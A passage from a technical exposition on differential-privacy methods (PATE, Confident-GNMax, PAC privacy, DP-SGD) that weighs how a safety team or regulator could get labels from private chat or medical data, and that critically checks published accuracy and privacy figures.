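Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007, solves this problem by looking at nearby datasets too. For a chosen smoothness β, it is

$$SS_\beta(D) = \max_{d \ge 0} \; e^{-\beta d} \max_{D' \text{ within } d \text{ steps of } D} LS(D')$$

where LS is the local sensitivity and each step changes one record. In PATE a step can change at most one teacher. The formula searches outward from the real dataset for places where ε would be more sensitive, and it discounts each place by how many steps away it is. As a result, smooth sensitivity can change by a factor of at most e^β between neighbours, and noise of that size gives away very little through its size. When the votes are lopsided, many teachers would have to change sides before ε became sensitive,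 so the discount is heavy and the noise can be small.

For one MNIST run in 2018, the student submitted 640 queries and got about 283 answers. The expected privacy loss was ε = 2.00. Publishing this figure safely raised the total to 2.52, and the published figure included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. For SVHN, the total rose from 4.96 to 5.45. Papernot and colleagues caution that they chose some settings with full view of the data, so a real data holder might do somewhat worse.

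Much of the saving from the data-dependent count is lost by the time its result can be published. For 283 answers at σ = 40, the data-independent count would have given an ε of about 3.0, plus a little for the checks on whether the teachers agreed. The data-dependent count, including the privacy loss from publishing it, is only about half a unit lower, even on a very easy task. The published figure is also less useful to the overseer because it may be lower than the true value. The hospital can't say how far off it is likely to be, because the standard deviation of the noise depends on private data and couldn't be released without its own privacy analysis. A regulator that wants a figure it can verify may prefer the higher one, which it can compute itself.

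### Fitting the noise to the disagreement

PATE adds the same noise to every vote and then calculates how much each answer revealed. PAC privacy, the guarantee behind Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's method for generating text, instead sets a limit on how much each answer may reveal and then adjusts the noise to meet it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", an older idea in learning theory. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) made PAC privacy work for long series of queries, even when an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

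Their method also uses 128 models trained on overlapping halves of the records. The data holder secretly picks one model at random to answer every query, and the noise hides which one it picked. For each query, the data holder runs all 128 models and measures how much their answers vary. If they all agree, the answer does not reveal which model was chosen, so it needs no noise. If they disagree, the data holder adds noise in proportion to the variation and releases the label with the highest noisy score.

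An attacker who watches the answers will gradually suspect some models more than others. The data holder therefore tracks what an ideal attacker would believe after each answer and uses that to set the next noise level. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the information leaked grows only in proportion to the number of answers. They measure it as mutual information, the average amount the answers reveal about the secret choice.

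With a budget of 2⁻³² per answer, an attacker who has seen a million answers can correctly guess whether a given record was in the chosen half at most 51.08% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with a PATE-style vote, holding both to the limit that corresponds to ε = 1. As the number of queries grew, the vote's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, while their method's accuracy levelled off.

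It levelled off at different heights on different tasks. These are the accuracies at the strictest budget, next to a model trained on all the data without privacy:

| Task | Without privacy | PAC privacy, 2⁻³² per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.1% | 69.1% |

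Accuracy barely changed between a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ and one 65,536 times stricter. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the models' predictions, which is the right explanation for queries on which all the models agree. The labels for other queries are much less reliable. For example, if there are two labels and one of 128 models dissents, the formula at the strictest budget requires noise thousands of times larger than the answer it hides, so the released label is a coin flip. Tightening the budget further can't make that label any less accurate. In the version for generated text, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that the noise changed the chosen model's word at 26% of the contested positions under the loosest budget and at 52% under the strictest.

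On hard cases, PAC privacy serves the chatbot company's safety team much worse than PATE does. A PATE vote of 180 to 70 still gives the majority's label 97% of the time at σ = 40, whereas under PAC privacy at the strictest budget, a chat that splits the models even slightly gets a random verdict. A looser budget would help, but it runs out quickly. At 2⁻⁸ per answer, accuracy on the film reviews was 84.5%, but the limit on the attacker's guesses reached the one for ε = 1 after 28 answers.

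The data holder can publish how much noise it added to each answer without weakening the privacy guarantee, and the safety team can then use a statistical test to discard labels that the noise may have changed. Zhu and colleagues used models trained on CIFAR-10 to label 210,000 pictures from another collection, and 58.7% of the labels were right. The test kept 40% of the pictures, of which more than 95% were labeled correctly, and the researchers trained a student model on those. But the discarded 60% would include most of the cases on which the models disagreed, which the safety team might have wanted most.

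PAC privacy's guarantee also differs from that of differential privacy. Its proof assumes that the attacker may already know the whole pool of records and is only trying to learn which half trained the chosen model. It therefore sets no limit on what the answers, or the published noise levels, reveal about who is in the pool. If the pool is an addiction clinic's patient list, PATE's guarantee covers the secret of who is on it, but PAC privacy's does not. PAC privacy's limit is also an average over the possible choices of model, whereas differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy is the stronger guarantee. When they say that 51.08% matches ε = 0.04, they mean only that the two give the same limit on this kind of guessing.

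The accounting is too cautious in one respect, because it counts the full privacy loss for every answer, including the unanimous ones that reveal nothing. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimate that the real leakage in their text experiments was about 17% of the amount counted. But they also planted artificial secrets in the training text and made some of the models memorise them. The system produced these secrets word for word at about the same rate even when its answers gave an attacker no measurable help in guessing whether a secret was in the chosen model's data. A company that used this method to release text based on its users' chats could therefore keep a promise to limit such guessing and still publish a customer's account number.

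## Answering only when the teachers agree

A split vote costs more privacy than a lopsided one and is more likely to produce a wrong label, so the data holder may do better not to answer at all. Papernot and colleagues added this option in 2018, in an algorithm called Confident-GNMax (GNMax is their name for the vote with Gaussian noise). When the safety team submits a chat, the chatbot company does the following:

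1. It counts the teachers' votes and takes the highest count.
2. It adds a Gaussian random number with a large standard deviation, σ₁, to that count.
3. If the result is below a threshold T, it abstains. The safety team learns only that there is no answer, and the student gets no label for that chat.
4. If the result reaches T, the company goes back to the original counts, adds fresh noise with a smaller standard deviation, σ₂, to each one, and releases the winning label.

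The check uses only the number of votes for the top label, not its lead over the second. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe it as a test of the margin, which is equivalent when there are two labels but not when there are more. If 125 of 250 teachers choose one of ten kinds of harm, the other 125 might all choose the same second kind or be spread across the other nine, and the check treats both cases alike.

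A higher threshold T makes the released answers more reliable but reduces their number. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025), which studies groups of language models without privacy noise, calls these quantities trust and yield. Papernot and colleagues suggest setting T between 0.6 and 0.8 times the number of teachers, so that a label with less than half the votes is unlikely to pass.

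### Every query pays for the check

An abstention depends on the private votes just as an answer does, so it also reveals something about them. One record can change the top count by at most one, which gives each check a Rényi privacy loss of λ/2σ₁². This loss applies to every query, including those the company refuses. The reduction in privacy loss for lopsided votes doesn't help here, because the check has so much noise that neither outcome is ever close to certain.

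The checks need large noise because there are so many of them. In the MNIST run with 640 queries and about 283 answers, σ₁ was 150 for the checks and σ₂ was 40 for the answers, so the fixed privacy loss from a check was 1/28 of that from an answer. With a noise scale of 40, the 640 checks together would have caused more privacy loss than the 283 answers.

Noise of 150 is a lot when there are only 250 votes. The table shows how often a query passes, calculated from the algorithm's definition. Papernot and colleagues used the first two settings for MNIST and SVHN, and the last is a hypothetical check with much less noise.

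| Top vote count, of 250 | MNIST: T = 200, σ₁ = 150 | SVHN: T = 300, σ₁ = 200 | T = 200, σ₁ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 63% | 40% | 89% |
| 240 | 61% | 38% | 84% |
| 200 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 130 | 32% | 20% | 4% |

In the MNIST setting, a near-unanimous query is less than twice as likely to pass the check as one that splits the teachers almost evenly. If half the queries had 240 votes for the top label and half had 130, the near-unanimous ones would make up only 65% of those answered. The check improves the mix of answers over hundreds of queries, but whether a single query passes is very weak evidence of how much the teachers agree on it.

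The SVHN threshold of 300 votes is higher than the number of teachers, 250, so even a unanimous vote fails 60% of the time. The reason for setting it so high is that it filters slightly better. With σ₁ at 200, a 240-vote query is 1.9 times as likely to pass as a 130-vote one when T = 300, compared with 1.6 times when T = 200. But the higher threshold also rejects most of the good queries. To get its 3,098 answers, the SVHN student must have submitted at least about 7,700 queries, which is practical only when public examples are plentiful. A hospital that tuned T on its real votes, as Papernot and colleagues did, would have to count that use of private data too.

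With newer accounting methods, refusing to answer a query can add almost no privacy loss. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts loss mainly for borderline queries, where the noise could easily tip the outcome either way. A query that almost certainly gets an answer, or almost certainly gets none, adds very little. The 2018 paper had considered a related technique and concluded that it didn't seem to help, because such a large fraction of its queries got answers. The newer method also needs outcomes that are close to certain, and with noise of 150 on 250 votes, practically every query is borderline. A data holder would need many more teachers to benefit, and ambiguous queries would still account for most of the privacy loss.

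### Asking only where the student is wrong

Confident-GNMax can spend privacy budget on labels that the student would have guessed anyway. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm, Interactive-GNMax, for a student that has already had some training. The student first gives each label j a score p_j, its estimated probability that the label is right. With M teachers, the data holder then checks whether

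$$\max_j \{ n_j - M p_j \} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_1^2) \;\ge\; T$$

Suppose 230 of 250 teachers label a chat harmful. If the student gives "harmful" a score of 0.9, the difference is 230 − 0.9 × 250 = 5 votes, and the query will probably fail the check. If the student's score is 0.1, the difference is 205 votes, and the query will probably pass and be answered by the teachers. When a query fails, the data holder checks how confident the student is. If the student is confident, it trains on its own prediction, and the votes aren't consulted again. Otherwise, it gets no label for that query.

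Papernot and colleagues check for disagreement first to avoid reinforcing a student's confident errors, but the noise weakens this protection. With the settings from their Glyph experiment (5,000 teachers, T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 2,000), if a student were certain of the wrong label and every teacher disagreed with it, the check would still miss the disagreement 23% of the time, and the student would then train on its own mistake.

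That experiment had two rounds. The student first submitted 6,000 queries under Confident-GNMax and got about 3,400 answers at ε ≈ 0.59, then submitted 10,000 more under the interactive version. It reached 73.2% accuracy at a total ε of 0.84. It is hard to tell how much the interactive version lowered ε, because the paper gives two results for a student trained with Confident-GNMax alone: 75.5% at ε = 2.03 in its results table and 73.5% at ε = 1.02 in the text. The appendix lists ε = 2.07 for the same settings, so the table is probably right. If so, the interactive student was about two points less accurate but used less than half the ε.

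The privacy proof relies on the student's predictions being public information, which they are because the student learned only from noisy labels. A regulator that mainly wants to hear about patients on whom the hospital's risk model and the records disagree might like to put that model in the student's place. The check would still work, but if the model learned directly from the hospital's records, the stated ε would limit what the votes reveal about patients but not what the model's scores reveal.

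### A moderate and an aggressive check

Papernot and colleagues ran the check on 25,000 Glyph queries with 5,000 teachers to see which queries it removes. They compared a moderate threshold of 3,500 with an aggressive one of 5,000, keeping σ₁ at 1,500 for both. This noise level was 30% of the number of teachers, compared with 60% in the MNIST run, so the check could better distinguish strong agreement from weak.

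The moderate check kept a large share of the queries with more than about 4,000 votes for the top label and many with 2,500 to 3,500, but it removed most of those with very high privacy loss. By the algorithm's definition, it passes a unanimous query 84% of the time and one with 2,500 votes 25% of the time. For the aggressive check, these rates are 50% and 5%. The aggressive check removed practically all the queries with poor consensus, but it also refused many that would have caused little privacy loss and almost certainly been answered correctly.

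In the interactive experiments, selection used about a third to a half of the privacy budget, even though the fixed privacy loss for a check at σ₁ = 1,500 is 1/450 of that for an answer at σ₂ = 100. Most of the answered queries had lopsided votes, so the data-dependent accounting reduced their privacy loss to almost nothing, but it counted the full fixed loss for every check.

### Cheap answers and correct answers

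Papernot and colleagues see a "synergy" between privacy and accuracy: labels with a low privacy loss also tend to be correct, so a data holder that refuses queries with a high privacy loss improves both. They have good evidence for this in average accuracy. When they trained students on equal numbers of labels, those trained on the filtered, noisy labels almost always did better than those trained on labels without privacy protection.

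An overseer may care more about the queries that the filter removes than the ones it keeps. Suppose the company's teachers split 130 to 120 over chats in which a user asks a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions. The safety team would badly want to know how to treat such chats, but Confident-GNMax is designed to withhold answers when the teachers are this closely divided. The student's average accuracy on public chats can rise while it learns less about the category the team was worried about.

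When a harm is new, the system may release a wrong label instead of abstaining. If only 40 of the 250 teachers were trained on examples of a new scam, the other 210 may well vote "harmless". In the MNIST setting, this vote passes the check 53% of the time, and the released label is then "harmless" 99.9% of the time. The abstention rate rises only from 37% of queries when no teacher votes "harmful" to a peak of 69% when half of them do. The released label is more likely to be "harmful" than "harmless" only once more than half the teachers vote "harmful". An abstention would be more useful than a wrong label to a safety team that wants early warning.

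Teachers can also fail to reach the threshold even when they don't really disagree. If the team asks for a short description of the trick used in a chat, and five descriptions are equally good, each gets about a fifth of the votes. Cohen and colleagues fix this by having all the teachers choose using the same random numbers. Each teacher's probability of picking each answer stays the same, but teachers with similar probabilities now tend to pick the same answer. When the researchers generated artificial instructions this way, the most popular next word consistently had at least 60% of the votes. With independent choices, it often had less than 20%.

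One version of their method also lets minority answers through. At ε = 1 for a single answer and δ = 0.00001, an answer needs the support of roughly 46 teachers to be guaranteed some chance of release, however many others disagree. The scam could then appear among the released answers, but not often, because the method releases answers roughly in proportion to their support. An answer backed by 46 of 1,000 teachers would appear less than 5% of the time, and the team would use up privacy budget on each of the other answers it drew while waiting for that one.

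### When all the teachers make the same mistake

The check measures agreement, which is evidence of correctness only if the teachers' errors are reasonably independent. Teachers trained on separate slices of the records can still make the same errors. If the company takes its labels from user reports, and users rarely report flattery that slowly draws them into handing over money, every slice will contain such chats labeled "harmless". The teachers will then agree nearly unanimously on the wrong answer, with little privacy loss. Assigning users to slices at random is otherwise good practice, but it makes all the teachers more likely to share this error.

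Chest X-rays provide a real example of such a shortcut. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that detect fluid around the lung. Doctors usually treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may still need diagnosis and treatment. Letting the model abstain when its confidence was low raised its average accuracy but did little for this group, because it made many of its errors there with high confidence. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. Jones and colleagues used the confidence of a single model, not a vote, but a shortcut present in every slice would probably mislead most of the teachers too.

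Language models often make the same errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Prompted PATE teachers all share one underlying model, so voting will probably correct even fewer of their errors.

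Unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. *Too good to be true*, by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, shows mathematically that unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion when there is some chance that the whole system has failed. The University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) illustrates this with an ancient Jewish law under which a suspect in a capital case could not be convicted if every judge voted guilty. If 250 teachers each had an independent 80% chance of being right about a chat, a 250–0 vote would essentially never happen. When one does happen, either the chat is easy or the teachers share a flaw, and the safety team can't tell which from the vote count. The team therefore needs some test chats whose correct labels it knows from another source, including chats on which it expects the teachers to be unanimous.

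### Sending the abstentions to people

A defender of the threshold could reply that a person can review the cases that get no answer. This works well for public chats. The safety team already has these chats and knows which ones got no answer, so it can label those by hand without opening any private record. By the post-processing property, this labeling adds nothing to the privacy loss.

Reading the unanswered chats takes the team time, and the noise in the check adds to that work. Suppose that 576 of 640 queries have 240 votes for the top label and the other 64, the hard cases, have only 130. In the MNIST setting, about 271 queries would go unanswered, and only 44 of those would be hard cases. The team would read about six chats for every hard one it found, and it would miss the other 20 hard cases, which would pass the check by chance and get labels little better than random guesses.

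The company could save this effort by using the exact vote counts to choose the chats with close votes for its own reviewers to label. But if it then shared those labels with the safety team, the list of hand-labelled chats would reveal which votes were close, which the noise is meant to hide.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider a similar choice in lending and in predicting reoffending. They object that abstention gives some people a decision supported by a model while others wait longer and depend on whichever official handles their case. They would rather show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, though they don't know whether warnings lead to better decisions. In PATE this would mean answering every query and releasing the result of the check as the warning. Under the fixed charge, ε for the 640 MNIST queries would rise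 from about 3.2 to 4.8, and the warnings would be as unreliable as the check.

Human review is also weaker when the chat or patient profile doesn't contain the answer. Sargeant and colleagues point out that an official deciding alone can't foresee the future any better than the model could. An invented patient has no later outcome to check, so a doctor who reviews the profile can only give an opinion. To do better, the doctor would have to find similar patients in the hospital's records and see what happened to them. If the doctor's conclusion rests on two or three of those patients and goes to the regulator without added noise, the differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

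At the chatbot company, the equivalent would be to open the logs of users whose chats resemble the query. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that reviewers read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that, under a ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data must tell users. Safety review would expose users in the same way. A company that adopted PATE because it had promised that its staff would not read the logs would have to break that promise to settle the cases on which its teachers disagree.

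## The student model and the accuracy it loses

The data holder releases labels that are used to train the student, which then classifies chats for the overseer. An overseer usually needs far more verdicts than the privacy budget allows. If the safety team sent a million chats to the teachers at σ = 40, the fixed privacy loss for each query would bring the total ε to about 795. A student trained on 1,000 labels has an ε of 5.99, and it can classify all million chats and any number of later ones with no further privacy loss.

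Direct voting also loses accuracy, because the data holder has to spread the budget over every answer. Wahdany and colleagues compared direct votes with students on five small tables of records. At ε = 10, direct votes had a balanced accuracy of 61.3%, while students trained with PromptPATE's method reached 68.6%. At ε = 1, direct votes fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and the students fell to 61.3%.

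### Learning from a hundred labels

The student needs few labels because it also learns from unlabelled public inputs, an approach called semi-supervised learning. In the 2016 MNIST experiment, the student had 9,000 images but used labels for only 100 of them. Papernot and colleagues trained it with a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that produces artificial images with a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In the version they used, the discriminator also sorts the real images by digit, so its eleven possible answers are the ten digits and "artificial". Training pushes it toward the given digit for a labelled image, toward any of the ten digits for an unlabelled one, and toward "artificial" for the generator's output. The discriminator learns how digits fall into groups from the unlabelled images, and uses the hundred labels to match each group to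 its digit. After training, it serves as the student.

This worked less well on Glyph, so in 2018 Papernot and colleagues switched to virtual adversarial training. It finds the small change to each image that would most alter the student's prediction, then trains the student to make the same prediction despite that change.

The 2016 paper also reports tests of other ways to save labels. Releasing each label's share of the votes, instead of only the winner, improved the student too little to justify the extra privacy loss. Requesting labels first for the inputs on which the student was least confident raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points for the same number of labels. An overseer using this method might lose more privacy per label than expected, because the teachers may also disagree on those inputs.

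### One teacher, the noisy label and the student

An accuracy figure for PATE can describe a single teacher, the label that wins the noisy vote, or the student. In the 2016 experiments, the three accuracies differed by as much as 14 percentage points.

| | One teacher (average) | Noisy label | Student | Trained on all the data, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.86% | 93.18% | 98.00% | 99.18% |
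| SVHN | 83.18% | 87.79% | 90.66% | 92.80% |

The accuracy that matters to an overseer is the student's, which can be higher than that of the labels it learned from. About seven of the hundred MNIST labels were probably wrong, but the student can learn to treat one mislabelled 4 among many correctly labelled 4s as an exception.

This correction works only if the errors are scattered, so it doesn't help when most teachers make the same mistake. Papernot and colleagues also warn that the student may learn less well from data such as medical records, whose categories were not designed to look different. Chats have the same problem, since a worried parent and a poisoner can ask about a drug overdose in almost the same words.

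A small set of labels may also leave out rare cases. If one public chat in a hundred involves a certain scam, a hundred randomly chosen queries will include no example of it 37% of the time.

### Finding suitable public data

PATE mainly requires public inputs that resemble the private ones. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) says the standard form of the method needs at least a small amount of public data. Papernot and colleagues thought this "should not greatly restrict" PATE, because public datasets exist for text, images and medicine. But their own "public" images came from the test sets of MNIST and SVHN, so they matched the private images about as closely as possible, and few overseers will have public data that similar to their private data.

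When the public data matches the private data poorly, the student learns little about the kinds of input the public data lacks. The teachers also have to vote on inputs unlike those they were trained on, so they are more likely to disagree, which wastes privacy budget, or to agree on a wrong answer.

The safety team could collect harmful chats that people have published, pay contractors to write some, or have a language model generate them. Ponomareva and colleagues describe similar substitutes, such as the published emails of the company Enron in place of users' emails. They caution that good substitutes can be hard to produce and that even judging their quality can be hard. For example, contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research dataset tend to be more articulate than real users and to censor themselves more. A contractor imitating a fraudster will probably also ask for help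 more openly than a real fraudster would.

Clinical notes are harder to replace, because realistic notes usually describe real patients, and PATE doesn't protect the student's inputs. A regulator would probably need notes invented by clinicians or a language model. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes the same dilemma for models pre-trained on public data. Results improve as the public data becomes more like the private data, but the assumption that the public data isn't sensitive also becomes more doubtful.

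Invented inputs are easier to produce for tables, but how well they work is less clear than TabPATE's headline result suggests. The paper's summary reports 71.2% balanced accuracy for TabPATE at ε = 10, compared with 68.6% for PromptPATE, which used real records as queries. However, Wahdany and colleagues' results for individual datasets average only 64.5% for queries invented from the column ranges, compared with 68.0% for PromptPATE. Using the better of TabPATE's two kinds of query for each dataset would raise its average to 69.6%, but finding the better kind requires a test on private data. When the task was to predict a number, real queries did clearly better, with a typical error of 61% of the spread of the true values, compared with 76% to 81% for invented queries.

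The safety team can't detect a poor match by testing the student on more public chats. The company could instead test the student internally on labelled chats from 4,000 users, one chat each, which it would set aside before training the teachers. It would then release the number of correct answers with a little noise added. Since no teacher trained on those users' logs, this test wouldn't add to anyone else's privacy loss.

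### The results from 2016 to 2018

The table gives the main student results from the two original PATE papers. Adult is a set of census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Glyph rows use the figures in the 2018 paper's results table, not those in its text. The ε values depend on the teachers' votes and leave out the extra privacy loss from publishing those values.

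| Dataset | Vote | Queries answered | ε | Student | Baseline without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Gaussian with threshold | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Gaussian with threshold | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
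| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Gaussian with threshold | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Gaussian with threshold | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Extra labels helped on SVHN, the harder digit task, but hardly at all on MNIST. Doubling the labels raised the SVHN student's accuracy by eight points. On MNIST, ten times as many labels quadrupled ε and raised accuracy by 0.1 points, which is one image in the 1,000 used for testing. The best SVHN result also had a weak privacy guarantee, at ε = 4.96.

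The loss on Adult is small partly because of how the task is scored. About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always gave that answer would be right about 76% of the time. The private student lost 1.3 of the nine percentage points that the ordinary model gained over this baseline.

On MNIST the best student was 0.7 points below its baseline, and on Glyph it was 6.7 points below. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the Glyph data explains the larger gap. Some symbols are five times as common as others, so a student needs many queries to get enough examples of the rare ones. The data also includes mislabelled images, which are outliers on which the teachers tend to disagree, so labelling them is likely to cause a high privacy loss.

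This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by balancing or cleaning the data. They report that a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77%, which is 1.5 points more than the best student achieved with about a nineteenth of the labels. A larger privacy budget would therefore probably have closed little of the gap. The baseline model had learned from 65 million images, while the student had a pool of 100,000, so much of the loss may come from the small amount of public data rather than the noise.

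*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* says that PATE generally does well when an ensemble of teachers can reduce class imbalance. Glyph is a reason to be cautious about this claim, because a random split gives every teacher the same imbalance as the whole dataset.

### Training one model with noisy gradients

PATE's main rival is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which trains a single model on all the private records. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, calculates for each one how the model's parameters should change to reduce its error (the gradient), and moves the parameters by the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C, so that no record can have a large effect, and then adds Gaussian noise. For a batch of L records with gradients $g_i$, the update uses

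$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where σ is now the noise as a multiple of C, not a number of votes. The finished model is differentially private, so the data holder can release it directly. It needs no teachers or public inputs, and no slice is too small to learn from.

In return, DP-SGD requires the data holder to control every step of the training. It can't be applied to a model that is available only through prompts, or to TabPFN when it is used as a fixed model, and it doesn't suit decision trees. PATE works with all of these. Bao and Bindschaedler say standard DP-SGD also takes 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, though newer versions come close to normal speed.

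DP-SGD also makes it harder to tune the model safely. Each trial of a new setting uses the private records again, and the data holder should in principle count the privacy loss. With PATE, the overseer can retrain the student any number of times on the same released labels and keep the version that does best on public data, without further privacy loss.

The early results favoured PATE. On MNIST in 2016, it reached 98% accuracy at ε = 2.04, while the best DP-SGD result was 97% at ε = 8. But PATE's student had thousands of extra public images. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) made the comparison fairer by pre-training the DP-SGD model on the same public images. It compared versions of both methods that let people have different privacy budgets, using Individualized PATE for the teacher votes. PATE was about one percentage point better on MNIST, at just over 97%, but on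 SVHN it reached only 63% to 66%, against 74% to 75% for DP-SGD. The paper attributes this to SVHN being too hard for teachers that each see a small slice of the data. However, if the pre-training used the images' true labels, DP-SGD had an advantage, because PATE gets only noisy labels.

Pre-training has since changed the comparison much more. Bao and Bindschaedler trained models with DP-SGD from 500 random starting points. These are the average accuracies:

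| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from scratch | 96.80% | 98.51% | 99.17% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 42.45% | 66.56% | 77.56% |
| CIFAR-10, after pre-training on public photographs | 97.83% | 98.01% | 98.32% |

At ε = 1, pre-training cut the accuracy lost to privacy on CIFAR-10 from 35 points to half a point. The best teacher-vote result in the same survey is 70.8% accuracy at ε = 2.92, from Private-kNN, which used only unlabelled CIFAR-10 images as public data. Teachers built on a strong pre-trained model might do much better, so these figures don't show that voting itself is the weaker method.

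The public data for pre-training doesn't have to match the private data closely. In another test at ε = 1, a model pre-trained on satellite photographs reached 70.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one pre-trained on computer-generated random patterns reached 72.5%. For language tasks, Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that general public text seems to be enough even when the private text is different. A chatbot company that already has a language model and millions of labelled logs would therefore probably get a better detector from DP-SGD than from PATE.

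*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) found that private training usually beat methods that add noise to predictions, but that noisy votes were most competitive with small training sets and when only tens or hundreds of answers were needed. Semi-supervised learning lets PATE manage with so few answers. A hospital with a few thousand records and a ready-made model for tables is closer to this case, although a direct comparison is still missing. The TabPATE paper lists DP-SGD at 52.3% balanced accuracy at ε = 10, but gives identical averages and margins of error for two unrelated methods. This looks like a copying mistake, so the figure is poor evidence against DP-SGD.

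### Whether the reported gains hold up

Noise makes results in private learning vary more from run to run. In the 500 CIFAR-10 runs from scratch at ε = 4, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%, although only the random numbers differed. That is a range of 5.6 points, compared with 3.6 points without privacy. A researcher can easily mistake one lucky run for an improvement.

Bao and Bindschaedler showed how easily selecting the best runs can create a false improvement. They drew ten runs of a single method, kept the best three as a "new" method, and compared them with three runs drawn at random. A common rule of thumb, which counts a gap larger than the two standard deviations combined as an improvement, gave a false positive 40% of the time at ε = 0.5. A paired statistical test gave one 19% of the time.

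They also repeated the experiments behind eleven recent techniques with claimed record results. The results all matched those in the original papers, but only seven techniques showed the full claimed gains on new datasets or models. All eleven were DP-SGD methods for images, so the study provides no evidence about teacher votes. An overseer should still ask for results from several runs, on data like its own, before relying on a claimed gain of a point or two.

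The evidence is less reassuring for PATE-GAN, a relative of PATE that trains a generator of artificial records, with teachers voting on whether each record looks real. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, tested six public implementations, three of them from members of the original team. None reproduced the published results overall. On average, they lost between 25% and 77% of the reported advantage over guessing, although a few beat the original figures on individual datasets. Two of the six had a single model that saw all the data instead of teachers.

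Some of the original PATE results are easier to check because Papernot and colleagues published their code and the teachers' votes for the digit datasets. Anyone can use these to recompute the labels and their privacy loss. The Glyph data isn't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the one experiment that applied PATE to millions of unbalanced and partly mislabelled records.

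## Medical records and the groups that lose most accuracy

PATE's first medical test is in an appendix to the 2016 paper. Papernot and colleagues took de-identified records of diabetic patients from 130 American hospitals and tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They kept 18 of the 55 columns and split 34,104 records among 250 teachers, or about 136 each. Each teacher was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. The teachers voted on 500 further records with Laplace noise at a scale of 20, and a student forest learned from the winning labels. On 6,352 records it hadn't seen, the student was right 93.94% of the time at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.81% for a model without privacy protection.

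The student's lead of 0.13 points is about eight patients, which is well within chance. The noise seems to have cost nothing.

But 94% is far higher than readmission models usually reach. When Devan Kansagara and colleagues reviewed such models in 2011, the nine tested on large American populations had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.65. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who was readmitted than to a random patient who wasn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both outcomes are equally common, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 61%.

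Papernot and colleagues describe their 46,806 records as balanced between the two outcomes, which would require 23,403 early readmissions. The full public dataset has only 11,357, out of 101,766 hospital stays. Unless the researchers duplicated records, at least three quarters of their data came from patients who didn't return within 30 days. In the full dataset, a model that always predicts "no early readmission" is right 89% of the time.

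The ε of 1.44 is also suspicious. It is the lowest value that the 2016 accounting can produce at δ = 0.00001, so the votes added almost nothing to it. By the paper's formulas, this requires that at least 237 of the 250 teachers agreed on average. Forests trained on 136 patients each wouldn't agree that much on a hard question with two equally common answers, but they would if nearly all of them predicted the common outcome every time, or if one of the columns revealed the answer.

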